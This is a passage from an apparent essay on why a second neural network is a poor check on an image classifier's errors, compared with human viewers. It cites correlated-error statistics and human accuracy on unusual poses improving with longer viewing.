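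That regularity makes a second network a poor check on the first. If their errors are unrelated, two viewers who each classify 70% of the pictures correctly will both misclassify 9% of them. If their κ is 0.5, they will both misclassify 19.5%. A person is a better check, because people tend to go wrong on different pictures. In the experiment, one network error was mistaking a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people used its overall shape and got it right.

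The best-supported difference is that people can correct themselves by looking longer. Their accuracy on unusual poses rose from 69.8% at 40 milliseconds to 98.9% with no time limit. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the brain may need time to gather more evidence, or to send signals from later stages of visual processing back to earlier ones. The five vision networks lack this feedback and take a fixed number of steps, so running one again on the same picture gives the same label. Future classifiers may be less limited, since Veerabadran and colleagues cite several studies in which networks with feedback connections resisted attacks better.

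Looking longer doesn't always help people either. A driver who stares at a barn façade from the road will keep seeing a barn until he walks around it. But an altered picture of a dog still looks like a dog to almost anyone, so a person who saw it would usually catch the classifier's error. Buijsman's user would need someone else to look at the picture for her.
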